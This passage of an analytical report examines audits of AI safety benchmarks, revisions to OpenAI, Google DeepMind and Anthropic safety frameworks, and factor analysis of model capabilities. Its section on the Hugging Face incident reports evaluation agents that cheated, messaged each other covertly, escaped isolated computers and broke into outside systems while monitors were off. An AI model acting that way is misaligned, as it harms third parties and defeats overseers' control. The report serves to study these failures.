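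MMLU supplies 59% of the questions and could dominate these totals, so Prandi and colleagues also calculated each category's share of each benchmark and averaged those shares across the six benchmarks. Hallucination still came first, at 61.6%, followed by unreliable performance at 31.2%.

Coverage appears much higher when measured as the share of categories with at least one question. By that measure, 17 of the 22 categories (77%) are covered, including autonomy, which has only five questions.

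### How far to trust the counts

The kappa values are high, but they provide little information about rare categories. If the model's count of 31 cyber questions is right, a sample of 597 drawn in this way would contain about 0.1 of them on average. The kappa values therefore mostly measure agreement on common categories such as hallucination and bias. The model also missed about a quarter of the capability labels the experts gave.

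The three zeros for capabilities are still believable, and the researchers could have predicted them, because the collection consists of questions with set answers. The audit's definition of CBRN capability includes knowledge, which an exam can test. Evading oversight, copying itself to another computer and carrying out AI research are actions, and a model can't perform them by answering an exam question.

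Prandi and colleagues also left out tests that would have changed their findings. Their list of benchmarks in use includes one called SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic both report using, but their collection does not. Companies also run specialised cyber and CBRN evaluations, some of which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Prandi and colleagues acknowledge such tests and say they wanted to examine the evidence companies disclose most often. That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't support their statement that there are no established methods for detecting self-replication. RepliBench, a public benchmark from the same year, has 86 tasks on that subject, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026).

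The audit's figures for the Code's four main risks are harder to defend. The Code doesn't fully specify which categories belong to each risk, so the researchers chose several for each one themselves and added up the labels. The table compares their totals with a narrower count. For the first three risks, this count includes only the capability that the risk is named after. For loss of control, it includes everything except "misalignment".

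| Risk | Labels counted | Reported coverage | Narrower count | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 | 0.33% |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 | 0.009% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 | 0.016% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 31 | 0.016% |

Hallucination and bias supply 94% of the labels for harmful manipulation. A wrong answer to an exam question may be called a hallucination, but it isn't an attempt to change anyone's mind. Prandi and colleagues similarly note elsewhere in the paper that MMLU mostly tests hallucination incidentally and does not distinguish it from a lack of knowledge. The 88.2% figure counts questions with both labels twice, so it isn't strictly a share of questions.

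For loss of control, 813 of the 844 labels are for misalignment, and most of those questions come from ethics exams. A model that can describe Kant's theory correctly may still resist being shut down. Another 11 labels, for "self-reasoning", belong to TruthfulQA questions about whether a model knows the limits of its knowledge, whereas the Code's example of self-reasoning is whether a model can tell that someone is evaluating it. Excluding both groups leaves 20 labels.

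More than half of the CBRN labels are for a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, and nearly all of these come from Humanity's Last Exam. The model gave the harmful-use label to 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions and the hallucination label to the same number. Prandi and colleagues regard the exam as a pioneering test of harmful use, but it seems at least as likely that the model attached a standard set of labels to most of the difficult questions, whatever their subject.

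The narrower counts are also imperfect, since a real cyberattack may depend on autonomy and tool use as well. But when the categories are added together, thousands of questions about stereotypes offset a shortage of tests on persuasion. A regulator who saw only the 88.2% figure might decide that manipulation needed no more work, although the benchmarks contain fewer than 650 relevant questions. The audit's broader conclusion, that these six benchmarks are not enough to assess the Code's four risks, still holds and is even stronger under the narrower counts.

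### Known risks and fixed questions

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. The researchers searched major AI conferences and a preprint library for papers with "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "fairness" or "privacy" in the title or abstract. They coded the papers in batches and stopped finding new patterns at about 160, but continued to 210 as a check. One researcher coded each benchmark and another checked the result.

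Their taxonomy divides risks by whether people who test AI for safety are aware of them and whether anyone understands them.

| Kind of risk | Meaning | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented failures with established tests | Toxic language | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Expected problems that nobody fully understands | New ways around a model's safeguards | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems that other fields understand but safety testers overlook | Errors on data unlike the training data | 5 |
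| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | Groups of AI agents copying one another | 2 |

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) cover known risks, partly because someone has to write a benchmark's questions in advance, and it is hard to write one about a danger nobody has thought of. Of the 210, 186 use fixed, predefined data. Red teams and other testers may be looking for unknown risks without publishing a benchmark, so the figures don't show that researchers have neglected these risks in general.

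The two exceptions show that more open methods can work. In one, researchers used a language model to generate many evaluations and found behaviour they had not anticipated, including a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A later benchmark for the same tendency would count as a test of a known risk, so some of today's known knowns must have first been found unexpectedly.

Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative, which seems right because they stopped collecting their sample when it became repetitive. Some of their other findings suggest that a benchmark can cover a category of risk but test it only in part. In 143 benchmarks, the model gives only a single reply, so a slow attempt to win a user's trust would not show up. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 72 state which risks they leave out.

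### From refusal rates to real requests

Even when every category has tests, the scores don't reveal how often people will encounter each harm. Yu and colleagues propose combining a model's refusal rate on a benchmark with the share of real requests that fall into the category:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, using prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. But two rows of their main table don't follow from the formula. For violence and extremism, the table gives a refusal rate of 0.806 and a prevalence of 0.0079, which would mean 1,533 harmful answers per million requests, but the printed result is equivalent to 11,500. For sexual content, the printed figures should give 9,014 per million, but the table has 1,200.

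The paper's appendix contains the explanation. It gives the refusal rates as 0.848 for violence and 0.806 for sexual content, so the main table has both the rates and the results of these two categories the wrong way round. The corrected calculation is:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Harmful answers per million requests | Main table, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 11 | 10 |
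| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 69 | 70 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.79% | 1,201 | 11,500 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 5.93% | 11,504 | 1,200 |

The error reverses the order of the two most frequent harms, but the general argument still holds, because refusal rates that differ by less than 20 percentage points lead to frequencies that differ by a factor of about 1,000.

The estimates are rough because they assume that the benchmark's requests are about as hard to refuse as real ones, and WildChat's users may not be typical. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that frequency leaves out severity. If one request in ten million asked for help with a dangerous pathogen and the model answered every one, the formula would give 0.1 harmful answers per million requests, and the category would come last in the table. A company that divided its testing effort according to these estimates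 would hardly test for biological weapons.

### Gaps by modality in 2023

Bench-2-CoP puts all work with images, sound and video into one category, "process multiple modalities". This category has 9,502 questions and accounts for about 81% of all the capability labels. Prandi and colleagues call this an illusion of coverage, because most of the questions are plain text that describes something visual, such as a diagram in a geometry problem.

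Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) used modality as a separate axis in an earlier audit, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They gathered every relevant evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023, provided it had already been applied to a generative AI system. They coded each one by the type of output it tested, by six areas of harm, and by whether it examined the AI system alone, people's interaction with it, or the system's effects on society.

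Three-quarters of the evaluations tested text, four tested audio, and none tested video. The lack of video tests was a serious gap even then, because in research the paper cites, people believed false information more readily as video than as text. Most evaluations also examined the AI system alone. Such evaluations can show that a system produces false statements, but not whether anyone believes them.

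Even the areas of harm that looked best covered had gaps. Of the 83 evaluations for representation harms, such as stereotyping, about 17% dealt with bias about binary gender and occupation. The researchers found much less on age, religion, disability or social class. They conclude that although a category with no evaluations clearly has a gap, even one with many may not be well covered.

These figures are now out of date. The audit also depended on what one group of people knew. It recorded only what AI systems produced, not what users put in, so a test that paired a harmless question with a dangerous picture would have counted as text. Still, coding each evaluation on three axes revealed the lack of video tests, which a list of harms alone would not have shown.

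### Forty benchmarks for agents

In the newest audit, Li and colleagues searched for benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 that test whether AI agents behave safely when they can use tools, run code or otherwise act. They found 40 and compared them with ten categories of risk. One researcher read each paper and rated each risk as a main focus, a secondary one or absent. Three language models then checked the ratings for mistakes and suggested no change to 99.1% of them. Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates how reliable the ratings are, because the models saw the researcher's answers first.

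The next table compares their counts with those for the closest categories in Bench-2-CoP. The categories match only approximately, and one audit counts benchmarks while the other counts questions.

| Risk for agents | Benchmarks with this as a main focus | Closest categories in Bench-2-CoP | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 | Collusion; conflict with other AI | 0 |
| Memory | 7 | None | – |
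| Autonomy and control | 6 | Autonomy; evading oversight; self-replication; power-seeking | 20 |
| Privacy | 6 | None | – |
| Malicious instructions hidden in data | 5 | None | – |
| Unsafe use of tools | 5 | Using tools | 191 |
| Direct misuse | 4 | Offensive cyber; CBRN | 48 |
| Misaligned goals | 4 | Misalignment | 813 |
| Harm to surroundings | 3 | Controlling physical systems | 277 |
| Robustness | 0 | Unreliable performance | 36,258 |

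The first and last rows show nearly opposite coverage of interactions between AI systems. Collusion and conflict between AI systems have no questions in Bench-2-CoP, but interaction between agents is the most common subject among the agent benchmarks. These benchmarks cover price-fixing, financial fraud and leaks of private information, among other things, so some tests for collusion do exist despite its absence from Bench-2-CoP.

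Robustness shows the reverse. Bench-2-CoP, by Prandi and colleagues, counts more than 36,000 questions on unreliable performance, while Li and colleagues found no benchmark that makes robustness its main subject and seven that touch on it. Li and colleagues wanted tests of whether an agent behaves the same way when a user rephrases a request, or whether one early mistake spreads through a long task. Prandi and colleagues agree that such tests are missing. They describe reliability as a catch-all and found no benchmark in their collection that systematically checks whether small changes to the input change the answer. The two audits differ mainly because Bench-2-CoP's category was broad enough to be filled with ordinary exam questions.

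The number of benchmarks in a category can also be misleading. All nine benchmarks for interacting agents run in isolated test environments and give the agents a fixed set of tools, and none tests how one agent's failure spreads to others. The benchmarks for harm to surroundings mostly test household robots in simulators and barely cover damage to digital systems. The six benchmarks for autonomy and control include tests of self-replication, sabotage and resistance to shutdown, so the field has begun to fill the gap that worried Prandi and colleagues. However, all six date from 2025 or 2026, and only one had passed peer review by early 2026.

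### Writing tests directly from a taxonomy

Evaluators could avoid empty categories by starting with the taxonomy and writing tests for every entry. AIR-Bench 2024, the source of the refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, does this with categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. Prandi and colleagues cite it as an attempt to test models against the concerns of different jurisdictions. Yu and colleagues reproduce its results for 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier, with overall refusal rates ranging from 25% to 85%.

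A benchmark like this covers its whole taxonomy by design, so auditing it with the same taxonomy would find no gaps. A useful audit would check whether the items suit the categories. A test of refusals measures a propensity, and it works well for harms that begin with a user's request but badly for harms that begin with the model. Suppose someone turned the Code's category of evading human oversight into requests such as "Help me hide this AI system's activity from its auditors." A refusal would show that the model declined to help a person deceive the auditors, but not whether it could hide its own activity or would try to.

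Items within one category can also differ more than the shared label suggests. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which requests labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, such as planning an attack and role-playing a story. A benchmark could cover that category with only role-play requests and never test whether a model helps plan an attack.

Prandi and colleagues propose a benchmark with balanced coverage of the Code's whole list. If "balanced" meant 100 questions for each of the audit's 22 categories, CBRN capability would get 100 questions, while the seven categories that the researchers associate with loss of control would get 700 in total. As in the financial aid experiments, the balance would depend on how finely the list divided each danger. The researchers also propose separate specialised benchmarks for the worst gaps, which would let evaluators give each danger the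 effort it needs.

A taxonomy from outside AI may be a better starting point for some harms. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark for conversations with American teenagers about mental health. They took the frequency of each problem from a national survey of young people and the severity levels from a clinical assessment scale. For suicide attempts that cause injury, they estimate that the potential harm from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

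That comparison mostly reflects how many teenagers use each company's chatbot, with assumed shares of 59% and 3%. Both models gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of cases. Dividing the estimated harm by the number of conversations gives about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5, so Claude did somewhat worse per conversation. The estimated total harm could help a health agency decide where to act first, but a parent choosing between the two models would need the harm per conversation.

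### Gaps that no category names

An audit produces a table with one row for each category. An empty row shows readers a gap, but the table can't show whether any tests exist for a hazard that has no row. Bench-2-CoP has no row for memory or privacy, so it could not have found a shortage of tests for either. Li and colleagues' matrix has no separate row for manipulation, although manipulation is one of the EU Code's four main risks.

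More careful counting or a larger collection of benchmarks would not remove this limit. Prandi and colleagues would report nothing about privacy however many questions they labelled. Relying on an official list does not solve the problem either. The Code mentions the concentration of power, damage to the environment, and the welfare of animals and other non-humans as examples of risks that developers should consider, but none of these appears by name among the capabilities and propensities that the researchers took from it.

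Broad categories can also hide gaps. An agent that works for a long time has to summarise its earlier conversation to save space, and the summary may drop a safety instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues knew of real incidents in which agents had lost such instructions and then taken destructive actions, but they found no benchmark for this problem. Their matrix didn't show the gap because the row for memory was full of tests in which an attacker plants false information. With seven benchmarks, memory looked like one of the best-covered risks for agents.

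Auditors can reduce the problem by labelling the same tests with two taxonomies built on different axes, as the comparison between Bench-2-CoP and the agent matrix roughly does. They could also add a category for tests of hazards not on the list, and read what ends up in it. This would uncover hazards missing from the taxonomy only if someone had written tests for them. Nobody had written a test for the loss of safety instructions from an agent's memory, so the extra category would not uncover that hazard.

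## Company safety frameworks before and after their categories changed

AI companies revise their lists of dangers every year or so, and the old versions stay public, so anyone can compare what a company tested before and after a change. This is weaker evidence than double coding, because a company's models, its rivals and the law usually change at the same time as its categories, and any of these could affect the tests. But in 2025 two companies moved in opposite directions within five months, when OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own in September.

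### Three frameworks and their revisions

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) had four categories, each with four levels of risk from "low" to "critical". OpenAI said it grouped the risks partly for operational efficiency and partly to keep the list short. It thought the list was almost certainly incomplete and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns".

Anthropic has changed the commitments in its framework more than the subjects it covers. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasons that if one developer pauses and others don't, the least careful developers will set the pace. The policy has had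 nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

| Framework | Categories |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; model autonomy |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. For research: long-range autonomy; sandbagging (underperforming on tests); self-replication; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
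| OpenAI, legal framework, May 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine-learning research |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; harmful manipulation; misalignment |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | CBRN weapons; automated AI research |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields |

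Some of the most important changes are in the thresholds, which the table leaves out. In 2023, one way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity was to exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". In 2025, OpenAI changed the scope to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The other way, carrying out a novel attack, stayed the same. When OpenAI's own experts assessed GPT-6 Astra, they described success against two systems, so under the 2023 wording the Critical verdict would have had to be based on a novel attack.

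The same biological ability can now lead to a milder response from OpenAI. In 2023, a model that enabled anyone to create a known biological threat was rated Critical, and OpenAI could not develop it further unless safeguards lowered the rating. Under the 2025 wording, that ability is rated High, which calls for safeguards before release but allows further development under tighter security.

OpenAI's treatment of self-replication changed even more. In 2023, OpenAI would have rated a model Critical if it could survive and copy itself on the internet at a profit, with little human instruction. In 2025, OpenAI made self-replication a research category, and the response it lists is to make it a main category.

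### Persuasion leaves one framework and enters another

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated persuasion by comparing a model with human persuaders. A low-risk model was about as persuasive as a poor article, a medium-risk model as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, and a high-risk model as a person able to change the course of a whole country. A critical-risk model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

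In 2025, OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. Yet it had earlier described persuasion at the Critical level as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". A manipulated election could do enormous damage without killing anyone, and that damage would be hard to express in money. The exclusion therefore seems to depend at least as much on how OpenAI chose to measure severity as on how dangerous persuasion is.

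OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (the written rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are. None of this commits it to measuring persuasion before each major release, which the old framework required.

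In 2023, the old category included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). The 2025 framework keeps both but moves them to research categories, with deception under "undermining safeguards" and social engineering under long-range autonomy. These categories concern people who stand in the way of an attack or supervise the model, and neither covers a model's ability to change the minds of millions of voters.

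OpenAI's published test results changed at the same time. In the February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI rated the model medium for persuasion and reported two automated tests in which it tried to persuade another model to hand over money or say a codeword. The card for o3 came out the day after the framework changed, and its preparedness results covered only the new framework's three main categories. OpenAI may have continued to test persuasion privately, but readers could no longer tell from the card whether a new model was more persuasive than the last.

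Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework added a harmful manipulation threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. Its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that November included results for harmful manipulation. The two companies were building similar kinds of models in the same year, so the technology alone is unlikely to explain their opposite decisions. They may have weighed the same evidence differently or used different standards for what belongs in a safety framework.

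OpenAI brought manipulation back into its documents in 2026 with the Frontier Governance Framework, whose four categories match the EU Code's four risks. This framework also covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework's.

The new category, harmful manipulation, has no tiers, while cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control each have three, with examples of what a model in each tier can do. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for those three categories, but its work on manipulation is still at an early stage. It believes monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release.

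A reasonable argument for that view is that the effect of an influence campaign depends on how many accounts spread the message and who sees it, and a laboratory test of the model would reveal neither. But monitoring starts only after people can use the model. It also can't easily measure whether a message changed anyone's mind, which an experiment with volunteers can. The law brought the category back, but it did not lead OpenAI to set a testable threshold.

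### Measurability as a condition of entry

Requiring a main category to be measurable makes some sense. If nobody can test for a capability, a threshold for it will never trigger a decision, and a company could list the danger for years without acting on it. OpenAI's standard is also fairly demanding, because the test has to closely track the potential for severe harm.

Being hard to test doesn't make a danger smaller. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. The research categories partly address this objection, since they cover less mature subjects and commit OpenAI to developing tests for them. But a subject can stay in a research category indefinitely, and while it does, OpenAI has no duty to measure it at every release.

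OpenAI applied the rule to nuclear weapons in 2025, moving them to the research list because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and nobody can study the danger fully outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. OpenAI still tests whether its models refuse high-risk requests about building weapons, but these tests don't measure how much a model could help someone who got past the refusals.

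Anthropic's policy has a similar bias towards what testers can measure, though Anthropic also gives other reasons. One of the policy's thresholds covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. It thinks that this field suits current models' strengths and that progress in it could quickly bring about all the other dangers, which are both good reasons to start there. It also says that AI research is "more tractable to assess". These tests could therefore miss a model that was unusually good at weapons research but mediocre at AI research.

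Progress in AI research is hard to measure, even though it is the easier field. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. In its example of an ordinary year, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms both triple, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic has to compare actual progress with what it would have been without much help from AI, which it can't observe directly once AI does much of the work.

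The threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings depends on how people use a system as well as on what the system can do. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals by stealth. Evaluators can test a model for stealth, but they would have to study the company to find out how much its staff rely on the model.

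OpenAI's 2025 revision also removed the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in the company's decisions. Mowshowitz argues that these levels had helped people think about how capable different models were. They would have been particularly useful for an ability that grows slowly, such as persuasion. With only High and Critical left, two successive models could both fall below High even if one was far more persuasive than the other.

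### Restricting a model without a threshold

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy is about cyberattacks. Earlier that year, however, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. So a company can evidently test for a danger and act on the results without having a threshold for it.

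OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra had much the same effect, but they followed from a Critical rating in a published cyber category. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as its first model to reach that level.

The main difference for outsiders is that they could check OpenAI's evidence against a threshold it had published long before Astra existed, and object if the two didn't match. Anthropic's choice may have been just as careful, but readers had no cyber threshold to judge it by, and they can't use it to predict what the company will do with the next model. Anthropic says its policy was never meant to be comprehensive and that its usage rules and other research deal with other concerns. That is a fair reason for a short list, but it makes the list a poor guide to what the company tests.

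### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents meant to work alone on isolated computers found a way to leave one another messages through a shared internal service. They also reached the internet, searched it for answers to their tasks, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research network. No person had directed them to do this. An unreleased research model did most of it, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

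The design of the test contributed. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Some agents tried increasingly risky approaches instead of giving up. Most had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they had read that the benchmark's scoring also checked whether a model had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check this, so the agents gained nothing by continuing, and a stolen answer would presumably have counted as evidence of hacking skill.

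OpenAI had received several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the messages and others reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. In early July, the agents' activity caused the shared service to fail. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

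### Category, capability estimate or monitoring

The categories are hard to blame for the incident, even though it spanned several of them, because OpenAI had already described much of this combination. The cybersecurity entry in its 2025 framework warns that a model with long-range autonomy might bypass the company's sandboxes (isolated computers for testing) or its monitoring, which would weaken OpenAI's ability to control every other risk. Two months before the incident, OpenAI had also published a category for loss of control, which includes a model evading its developer's controls.

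At the High level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment" in only one of its main categories, cybersecurity, as the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also notes. It is unclear whether running a model through a benchmark counts as deployment. The framework also calls for testing models that hardly ever refuse, with the best available tools, so that the results show what a determined attacker could achieve. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it means a company may be running the most dangerous version of its model during the tests.

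Constantin reports a different explanation from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said that monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. This is probably true of the research model, but it can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale, as High in cybersecurity, which means it can automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Even an estimate of High, one level below Critical, was a good reason to watch the tests closely.

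OpenAI may have misjudged the models' propensities more than their capabilities. Its investigation found that they cheated, persisted with seemingly impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. It also found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. The framework's three main categories are all capabilities. Two of the research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, involve propensities, but OpenAI did not have to test for those before each release. In this sense, the choice between categorising by capability and by propensity did matter, because ExploitGym was built to test whether a model could break into systems, and the evaluators also needed to know whether it would do so outside the task.

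The evidence for a monitoring failure is more direct. OpenAI had systems that read a model's written reasoning and flag suspicious plans, but they were not running on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the alert of 27 June did not lead anyone to stop the evaluation.

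The monitors were absent because of how OpenAI had classified its own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was the internal use of its best models and the largest training runs. A cybersecurity evaluation fell outside both groups. This internal ranking of workloads was therefore probably the classification that mattered most, and revising the Preparedness Framework's three main categories would not have corrected it.

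Similar incidents at other companies also suggest that OpenAI's list was not the main cause. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models broke into real systems during testing, and Anthropic organises its thresholds differently and has none for cyber. In all of these incidents, capable agents were attempting demanding tests before release. OpenAI later found that using the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT product could make its model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. Evaluators can't use those protections in every test, because some protections would hide the capability they want to measure.

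### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework. It planned to revise the framework to cover safeguards in both training and deployment and to account for the environments in which models operate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated to 2023, and that OpenAI attributed the new safety measures to Astra's cyber capabilities as well as the breach.

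In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. It had not done so when it rated Astra Critical and released it in September 2026, so the release fell under the 2025 version, which had no detailed standard for Critical safeguards. OpenAI had added many protections by then, but it was deciding what would be sufficient while it prepared the release.

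Later documents give some idea of what may replace the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have a structured, evidence-based account of the risks before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework for these practices. The company's *Safety* page lists no new version of the Preparedness Framework among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November.

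OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, groups safeguards by stage: containing models during research, testing and monitoring them during staff use, and preventing misuse and misalignment after release. If the revised framework follows this outline, it would be organized partly by stage. A benchmark run like the one in July would then clearly fall under the research stage and its containment rules. Evaluators could not learn from a list of stages which capabilities to look for, so OpenAI would still need its existing categories or something like them.

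### Whether new categories cause new tests

In several of these cases, the tests or the evidence came before the category. OpenAI split up "model autonomy" in 2025 partly because it already used different tests for self-improvement than for long-range autonomy and self-replication. Google DeepMind had studied how AI systems manipulate people before it set a threshold for harmful manipulation. Because earlier research contributed to both the categories and the tests, a reader who saw only the new categories and the later test results might wrongly conclude that the categories had produced the tests.

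The Hugging Face incident led to new tests but no new category. OpenAI built the tempting version of ExploitGym's hardest tasks that it later used on Astra. It also reported a test of what a model does after an automated reviewer blocks one of its actions. The model can stop or look for a safer method, but it fails if it tries nearly the same thing again or exploits a weakness to get around the reviewer. OpenAI could use both tests to assess the safeguards that its existing cyber category required.

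Persuasion is the strongest case for an effect in the other direction, because results disappeared from a system card as soon as the category left the framework. But a single decision that persuasion mattered less could have removed both the category and the results. OpenAI was also releasing models more often and wanted quick tests, which was a reason to avoid slow experiments with human volunteers. That reason doesn't apply to the two persuasion tests in the GPT-4.5 card, which were both automated.

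A company could find out how much its categories matter by running a dropped category's tests on several more releases and publishing the results. If OpenAI had done this with persuasion, readers would know whether its models had become more persuasive since GPT-4.5 and whether the risk had grown enough to restore the category.

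## Whether capability categories match patterns in test scores

A company can put two tests under "cybersecurity" without knowing whether they measure the same ability. If they do, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and scores on the two tests should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a chemistry test. Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that measurement theory requires both patterns. If scores on all tests correlated equally, they would give no reason to treat cyber capability as separate from general ability. Boyd's view of kinds as clusters of properties would imply much the same requirement.

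### How factor analysis works

Researchers usually look for these patterns with factor analysis. They collect the scores of many models on many tests, calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and search for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations. For each model,

x = Lf + e

Here x is the model's test scores and f is its position on each factor. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor, and e is whatever affects only one test, such as confusing instructions or luck.

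Suppose many models take tests of coding, biology and hacking. In this invented example, coding correlates 0.72 with biology and 0.63 with hacking, and biology correlates 0.56 with hacking. If a single factor explains all three correlations, each one equals the product of two loadings. The loading for coding is then

√(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9

The loading for biology is 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8, and the loading for hacking is 0.63 / 0.9 = 0.7. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance (how much its scores vary between models) that the factor explains. For loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, or about 65% on average.

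This doesn't prove that there is only one factor, because three loadings can usually reproduce any three positive correlations. Adding a fourth test provides a check. If a second hacking test correlates 0.54 with coding and 0.48 with biology, its loading is 0.6. The first hacking test's loading is 0.7, so the two should correlate 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. An observed correlation of 0.70 would mean that the hacking tests share something beyond the general factor, which would support a separate cyber category.

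### From three factors to one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed test scores from 29 language models, GPT-3 and its contemporaries, and found three factors. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the ability to predict text). The factors reproduced the correlations between scores rather poorly, as the researchers had expected with so few models.

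Larger studies have mostly found one dominant factor. Kearns describes a 2024 study in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to sort tests into categories from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. The categories did not fit the scores of 591 models, but a general factor with one smaller factor did. Kearns then analysed 4,395 models and again found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reached similar results, but both took their scores from the same leaderboard, so they are not fully independent.

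Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, are the main exception, with eight factors.

| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors explain 33%, 31% and 17% of total variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor explains 65.6% of total variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
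| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Largest of five factors explains 72% of shared variance |
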